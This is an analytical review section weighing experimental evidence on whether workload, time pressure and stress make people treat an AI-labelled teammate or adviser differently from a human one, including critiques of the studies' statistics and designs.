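In *Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021), mixed human-AI teams outperformed all-human teams, but their members rated their shared understanding 58% lower. Graffius describes a 2026 experiment in which students discussed a mountain-rescue dilemma in teams of three. In the 16 teams with one AI member, the AI talked the most and contributed the least new information. Students in those teams responded less to each other and felt less belonging than students in the 17 all-human teams. These effects could eventually harm a team that stays together, but an 18-minute discussion is too short to show that.

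Treating an AI differently from a human teammate helps most when the difference matches what the AI does well. In the advertising experiment, people who left more of the text to the AI produced better-rated text but fewer ads. Someone's opinion of the AI could change how much they left to it within minutes. The AI's share of the writing was 6.6 percentage points higher in the three minutes after people first praised its work than in the three minutes before, while human partners' share did not rise after praise. People with an AI also edited the text far less than people in human pairs did, and edited the images more often. This division of work was sensible because the AI wrote well but was weak on images, though their images still received lower ratings.

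## What high workload and stress change

People who are short of time or attention tend to follow an AI's advice more. Premise 5 makes a different claim, that high workload and stress make the AI label more harmful. Few experiments have varied both the label and the demands of the task. In the clearest of them, people moved further towards advice they thought came from an algorithm when the problems were harder.

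### Task load, workload, stress and arousal

Task load is what a task demands of a person, and workload is the effort the person experiences in meeting those demands. In the flood task, an experimenter can raise task load by giving the participant six boats instead of three, or by making the water rise faster. Researchers often measure workload with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about mental, physical and time demands, effort, performance and frustration.

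Stress is a bodily and emotional response to demands that feel threatening or too great to meet. Someone steering a single boat might feel it if she thinks a child is waiting on a roof. Arousal, the body's general level of activation, rises with stress but also with excitement or concentration, so measuring it can't show by itself that someone is stressed. Zhang (2026) notes in *Working Easier or Working Harder* that pupils widen with mental effort but also respond to lighting, fatigue and emotion.

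Raising task load doesn't always raise workload. Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, doubled the frequency of disturbances in a joystick task, but workload scores hardly changed (49.8 against 51.7 on a scale from 6 to 126). Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, made the same change while participants also had an extra task, and scores rose from 66 to 77.

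Too little work can also harm performance. Zhang cites research in which people with too few demands became passive and stopped making an effort. In an experiment that compares "low" and "high" load, participants may therefore be bored in the low-load condition.

### How pressure could open or close a gap between labels

One prediction is that pressure makes people worse at the task, so they have more to gain from following any partner, human or AI. A rival prediction is that pressure leaves people less capacity to watch and adapt to an unfamiliar partner, so they fall back on what they already believe about people and machines.

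The first prediction can produce a label effect even if nobody's opinion of either partner changes. Suppose a participant believes that a human partner chooses well 72% of the time and an AI partner 65%. She follows a partner whenever she thinks that partner is more accurate than she is.

| Her own accuracy, as she sees it | With a human partner | With an AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Decides alone | Decides alone |
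| 70% | Follows the partner | Decides alone |
| 60% | Follows the partner | Follows the partner |

If load lowers her accuracy from 80% to 70%, the label starts to matter, but it stops mattering if load lowers her accuracy further, to 60%. Her rating of each partner stays the same throughout.

The same thing happens in a group whose members differ in skill. Suppose their estimates of their own accuracy are spread evenly over a range of 20 percentage points, and load moves the whole range down.

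| Load | Own accuracy | Follow a human | Follow an AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 70% to 90% | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
| Moderate | 60% to 80% | 60% | 25% | 35 points |
| Heavy | 50% to 70% | 100% | 75% | 25 points |
| Extreme | 40% to 60% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The label matters more under moderate load than under light or extreme load, so experiments that compare different levels can reach opposite conclusions about whether load increases the label's effect, each correct for the levels tested.

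These examples assume she expects load to affect only herself, but she may also think that people panic under pressure and machines don't. If she lowers her estimate of the human partner to 60% and of the AI only to 64%, she will follow the AI at levels of load where she would ignore the human.

The second prediction works through perceived competence. In the earlier example, a participant expected 75% from a human and 60% from an AI. Her expectations had a weight of 0.4, so she rated the human at 78% and an equally good AI at 72%. If she is too busy to watch closely and that weight rises to 0.7, she rates them at 76.5% and 66%, and the gap grows from 6 points to 10.5.

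If high workload makes people rely more on their expectations, it puts an AI teammate at a disadvantage only when they expected less of it than of a human to begin with. The students who searched slides for camouflaged soldiers expected far fewer errors from a machine than from a person, so this effect would have increased the machine's advantage.

### AI advice against the clock

Most experiments on pressure use an AI or a simpler automated aid, with no human partner for comparison. They can show whether pressure changes how much people rely on a machine, but not whether it changes the effect of labelling a partner as AI or human.

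In a pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants made estimates and received advice from an AI, with and without time pressure. They gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

Participants may have followed the AI more under time pressure because they had less time to check it. They may also have trusted themselves less, but *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to report the same experiment, gives some reason to doubt this. Participants' confidence in their estimates was almost the same with time pressure (3.63 on a five-point scale) as without it (3.65). However, they were rating estimates made with the AI's help, which may have restored confidence that they had lost.

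In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure made people rely more on an AI's advice, but they used it less appropriately and made less accurate decisions. To see how reliance can rise while accuracy falls, suppose an AI makes 80 good proposals and 20 bad ones. With plenty of time, a participant accepts 60 of the good ones and 4 of the bad ones. In a hurry, she accepts 58 good ones and 14 bad ones, so she follows the AI eight more times but accepts two fewer good proposals and ten more bad ones.

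The same experiment put other participants under a different kind of pressure, the threat of losing money. They spent 40% longer on their first decision than people under no special pressure, and 10% longer considering the AI's advice. But they too used the advice less appropriately and were less accurate overall. A deadline and a high stake can therefore have opposite effects on how long people think, and experiments that combine them as "pressure" may hide the difference.

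The researchers believe that the time limit stressed people and that this stress led them to rely on the AI. But a time limit also changes the task, so people might have done the same while calm. To separate the effect of stress from that of the time limit, an experimenter could stress some participants beforehand, for instance by having them give a speech to unfriendly judges or hold a hand in ice water, and then give everyone the same task with the same amount of time. To test premise 5, half of the stressed participants and half of the others would also have to believe that their partner was human.

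*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) hypothesizes that time pressure increases overreliance when people see the AI's answer first, but not necessarily when they have to answer before seeing it. If so, a partner's suggestion in the flood task would be harder to resist under time pressure if it came as soon as a boat was free than if the partner waited for her to choose a destination.

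### Busy people and machines that act on their own

High workload also makes people less likely to step in when a machine acting on its own goes wrong. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. They were worse at noticing the displays' failures when their workload was high. They missed about 2.5 times as many failures when the automation stayed silent about a real problem as when it raised a false alarm.

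Each display's reliability had little effect on how well people caught its failures, and people divided their attention about equally among the three displays. They seem to have trusted the displays more or less as a single system. If busy participants in the flood task treated their partners the same way, a partner's label might have little effect on how closely they watched that partner.

Trust may also not predict well how much busy people use automation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators do several simulated flight tasks at once. The aviators could switch on automation themselves or do so when the system prompted them. They followed more prompts when their workload was higher, but neither their general trust in technology nor their trust in this system predicted how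 much they used the automation.

This is evidence against premise 3 in the conditions where the harm should be greatest under premise 5. But the study had only 17 aviators, so it could have missed a moderate link between trust and use. Workload also varied partly with how each aviator experienced the tasks, so higher workload may not have caused the extra compliance. Using the automation improved performance but did not make the work feel easier.

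### Trust in an aid that nobody has time to watch

Load has lowered trust in some multitasking experiments, raised it in others and left it unchanged in the rest. The best-known series uses a NASA flight simulation in which participants keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching four engine gauges. An automated aid warns them of gauge faults, and 70% of its warnings are correct. The experimenters raise the task load by making the target drift more often, which does not affect how well the aid works.

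Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) found that people trusted the aid less and looked at the gauges less when the joystick task was harder. Sato and colleagues attribute the result to participants being too busy with the joystick to see enough of the aid's behaviour to judge it properly. This resembles the second prediction, but nobody compared the aid with a human assistant.

Two later experiments added other conditions. The table shows average trust in the aid's performance, on a scale from 5 to 60.

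| Experiment | Condition | Easier joystick task | Harder joystick task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No penalty for doing badly | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| 2019 | Told they might have to repeat the experiment | 45.2 | 48.5 |
| 2022 | Told to let joystick performance slip | 45.5 | 40.4 |
| 2022 | Told to put the joystick task first | 42.8 | 42.8 |

In the 2019 experiment, Sato and colleagues found that a heavier load lowered trust when little was at stake and raised it when participants had something to lose. The data were about 4.6 times as probable if the effect of load depended on the stakes as if it did not, which is moderate evidence. The evidence for a change within either group was weak. (The 2022 paper says that load lowered trust only when the risk was high, but the original averages show the reverse.)

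In the 2022 experiment, Sato and colleagues again found less trust under a heavier load, but only among people who had been free to neglect the joystick. The share of time spent looking at the gauges fell from 13% to 11% under the heavier load, with no good evidence that the drop differed between the two groups. This does not fit well with the idea that people trust the aid less because they watch it less. A second trust questionnaire showed no clear effect of load.

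Interruptions also add to people's workload. Sato, Jackson and Yamani (2024), in *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking*, found that the number of interruptions affected how quickly people responded but not how much they trusted the automation.

Even if load reliably lowered trust in machines, premise 5 would not follow, because a participant who is too busy to watch an AI partner is also too busy to watch a human one and may misjudge both.

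### Harder problems with two labels

In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) varied both the stated source of the advice and the difficulty of the problem. In three experiments with 1,500 people in total, participants guessed how many people were in a photograph, received advice and could then revise their guess. The researchers attributed the advice either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 other people. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

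In the first experiment, all the advice was correct. On easy photographs, people gave the algorithm's advice about 0.11 more weight than the crowd's. On hard photographs, the weight they gave the crowd's advice rose by 0.13 and the weight they gave the algorithm's rose by about 0.17, so the algorithm's lead grew slightly, from 0.11 to 0.14. Both increases fit the first prediction.

In the second experiment, each person received advice from both sources. The algorithm had no significant lead on easy photographs, but it had a lead on hard ones. Difficulty therefore created a gap between the labels, as in the invented example, but this gap favoured the algorithm. The algorithm's extra lead on hard photographs was between 0.036 and 0.038 in all three experiments.

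Participants may have thought that a dense crowd is harder to count by eye than with software. If so, the result depends on the task, and difficulty might push people towards human advice when they have to predict which family will refuse to leave its house. Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments found either no effect of difficulty on the preference for algorithms or the opposite effect, but they argue that their own experiments varied difficulty more strongly and precisely.

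In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. This lowered the weight participants gave to the crowd's advice by 0.11 and to the algorithm's by more than 0.14. People's extra reliance on an AI for hard problems could therefore shrink if the AI makes worse mistakes on them.

These results are still weak grounds for predicting what happens in a team under pressure, because judging a hard photograph differs from working to a deadline, and advice from 5,000 strangers differs from a teammate's advice. *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task* also reports that, after adjusting for question difficulty, people changed their answers more often when advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm than when it was labelled as coming from other people. The adjustment makes the comparison of labels fairer, but it doesn't show whether the label matters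 more on hard questions.

A deadline could also matter because people may take longer over a machine's advice. In the first experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants accepted advice more slowly when it came from an algorithm than from a human, but they agreed with both equally often. The researchers model a decision as evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold. In their model, people needed more evidence before they accepted or rejected an algorithm's advice.

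If a time limit cut off the slowest decisions, people might accept less advice from the algorithm than from the human, creating a label effect where there had been none. But people in a hurry may instead settle for less evidence from either source. The participants already leaned towards agreeing before they weighed any evidence, so this would probably make them agree more often with both.

### When a person and a machine disagree

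In 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide. The automatic warning systems told one crew to descend and the other to climb. The first crew descended, but the second did too, because an air traffic controller had told them to, and the planes collided. Pearson, Welk and colleagues use this case to introduce an experiment on conflicting advice in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*. The accident shows what can happen when people with only seconds to decide follow a human's instruction over a machine's, but one crew's decision can't show that time pressure causes such choices.

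In the experiment, 126 students chose the safest route for a military convoy. A map pointed to one route, and a human intelligence officer on video recommended another. Students who reported a higher workload reported less trust in the map, and those who saw more risk trusted the officer more. Neither pattern appeared in students' reliance on the sources, and they did not follow one source significantly more often than the other.

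This fits premise 5 only loosely. Everyone did the same task, so workload varied only in how students experienced it, and those who struggled with the map may have both worked harder and trusted it less. The workload questionnaire was also unreliable, as answers to its six questions correlated only weakly. The main analysis tested whether workload predicted trust in the map but not in the officer, so students with a higher workload may have trusted both less. The map and the officer, a man on video, also differed in much more than their labels.

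### Steering a spacecraft through smaller rings

The virtual spacecraft experiment by Qin and colleagues is the main evidence that an AI teammate does more harm as a task gets harder. Teams of three steered the craft through a series of rings, with one member controlling movement left and right, another up and down, and the third the speed. Ten teams were all human, and in the other 12 a hidden expert posing as an AI controlled the speed.

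All-human teams passed more rings overall. The difference was not significant on the largest, easiest rings (P = 0.44), but it was significant on the medium rings (P = 0.027) and just significant on the smallest (P = 0.049). Participants teamed with the supposed AI also talked less. Qin and colleagues conclude that an AI teammate has a disproportionately negative effect on harder tasks.

The P values don't show that the gap changed with difficulty. A significant gap and a non-significant gap may not differ significantly, and Qin and colleagues report no test for such a change. Their statistics imply gaps of about 0.34, 1.02 and 0.90 standard deviations on the large, medium and small rings, each with a margin of error of nearly ±0.9. The true gap could be the same size for all three, and the measured gap was no larger on the small rings than on the medium ones.

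The rules of the game would also make a constant disadvantage look like a growing one. Every trial began with five large rings, followed by five medium and five small ones, and ended as soon as the team missed a ring. If one kind of team passed each ring 95% of the time and another 92%, whatever the ring's size, the gap between the percentages of teams still playing would widen as the rings got smaller.

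| Rings | Average passed at 95% | Average passed at 92% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five | 4.3 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Middle five | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Last five | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The gap more than doubles because the second team has dropped out more often before reaching the small rings, although it is no worse on them than on large ones. The experimenters could have avoided this by starting some trials with the small rings or by counting only the rings each team attempted.

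The extra control movements that participants made with the supposed AI also give no sign that load made people compensate more for it. The excess was about 2.6 to 3 standard deviations on the large and medium rings, but only about 1 on the small ones. On the large rings, people steered far more and the team did about as well, perhaps because extra steering does less harm there.

The bodily measures are just as hard to interpret. Participants with the supposed AI had wider pupils on average, which suggests higher arousal. As the rings got smaller, pupils widened further in the all-human teams but not in the other teams. Participants with the supposed AI also blinked more, which Qin and colleagues say could mean either that they were less engaged or that they had more to think about. Neither measure shows that participants with the supposed AI were more stressed, or that difficulty added to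 any stress they felt.

These results also don't isolate the effect of the AI label. The all-human teams took part in the first phase and the teams with the supposed AI in the second, so anything that changed between phases could have affected the results. The difference in skill between the human newcomer and the supposed AI could also matter more on small rings. Three newcomers may learn to fly together at a pace that suits them all, while an expert may set a speed that the other two can't handle.

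### Searching a burning building

In *When robots reshape teams*, Spenceley and Mehta (2026) gave 42 people a demanding team task but did not vary how demanding it was. In each three-minute trial, a mission commander and a safety officer searched a virtual building for victims while avoiding fires. A navigator gave directions when asked. In some trials the navigator was a researcher posing as another participant, and in others it was a virtual robot that a hidden experimenter controlled, but both gave the same information.

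Commanders trusted the robot navigator less than the human one, by 0.69 standard deviations. Safety officers, who dealt with the navigator less, showed no significant difference in trust. Teams found fewer victims per trial with the robot (4.21 against 4.72), but this difference was not significant. The published figures are compatible with anything from a gain of about 5% with the robot to a loss of about 27%, so they don't show that performance was unaffected.

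Neither commanders nor safety officers reported more mental effort with the robot. This matches the pooled studies, which found no clear difference in workload between AI and human partners. But teams with the robot stopped longer to discuss what to do, for about six seconds instead of one. The extra time is less than 3% of a three-minute trial, but it could matter more in a real fire.

Commanders may have trusted the human navigator more because they had already met that person. Before the search, each pair of participants spent five to ten minutes planning a picnic with the researcher who later played the human navigator. The robot did not take part. Spenceley and Mehta also did not correct for the large number of comparisons they made, which raises the chance that some significant differences are accidental.

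The experiment shows that people can trust a robot less during urgent work without a clear loss of performance. To test premise 5, the researchers would also have needed a calmer version of the search, to see whether trust fell less.

### A direct test that exists as a plan

*Two Many Cooks* (Rosero, Dinh and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that would vary both the partner's label and the task load in a real team task. Participants play *Overcooked 2*, a video game in which two cooks prepare as many orders as they can before time runs out. The partner is always a trained human, but half of the participants believe it is an AI. Everyone plays three levels with a low task load and three with a high one.

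Rosero and colleagues expected a high task load to harm communication and scores whether people believed their partner was a human or an AI, and to do more harm when they believed it was an AI. These hypotheses closely match premise 5. The planned sample was about 102 experienced players, but the paper reports no results.

An earlier pilot with the same game can't fill the gap. In *CHAOPT*, Bishop, Burgess and colleagues tested nine people before the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted their work, and only one participant played with a supposed AI. The pilot did show that the game can vary in difficulty, since scores fell steadily over the first three levels the researchers analysed.

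The plan measures task load by what happens in each level and workload by asking the players, so the researchers could tell whether a busier kitchen felt harder. It also limits the partner to the game's emoticons, which makes it easier for the partner to behave the same way under both labels.

One of the study's main measures, communication quality, could still mislead. Rosero and colleagues define it as the share of the participant's spoken commands that the partner accepts and carries out. Like the people who played Vero, the hidden human may react to rude treatment, in this case by carrying out fewer commands. The score would then partly reflect the partner's behaviour.

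The researchers also plan to study perceived competence, but the team questionnaires they list measure feelings about the team and its cohesion. If load harmed the teams with a supposed AI more, they could not tell whether a lower opinion of the partner's ability was the cause. They would need to ask players how many orders they thought each cook could handle, before and after the kitchen became busy.

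The sample might also be too small. Premise 5 predicts that scores drop by a different amount under load with a supposed AI than with a known human. With 51 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting that difference only if it is about 0.56 standard deviations or larger. If pressure made the label somewhat more or less harmful, this experiment would probably miss it.
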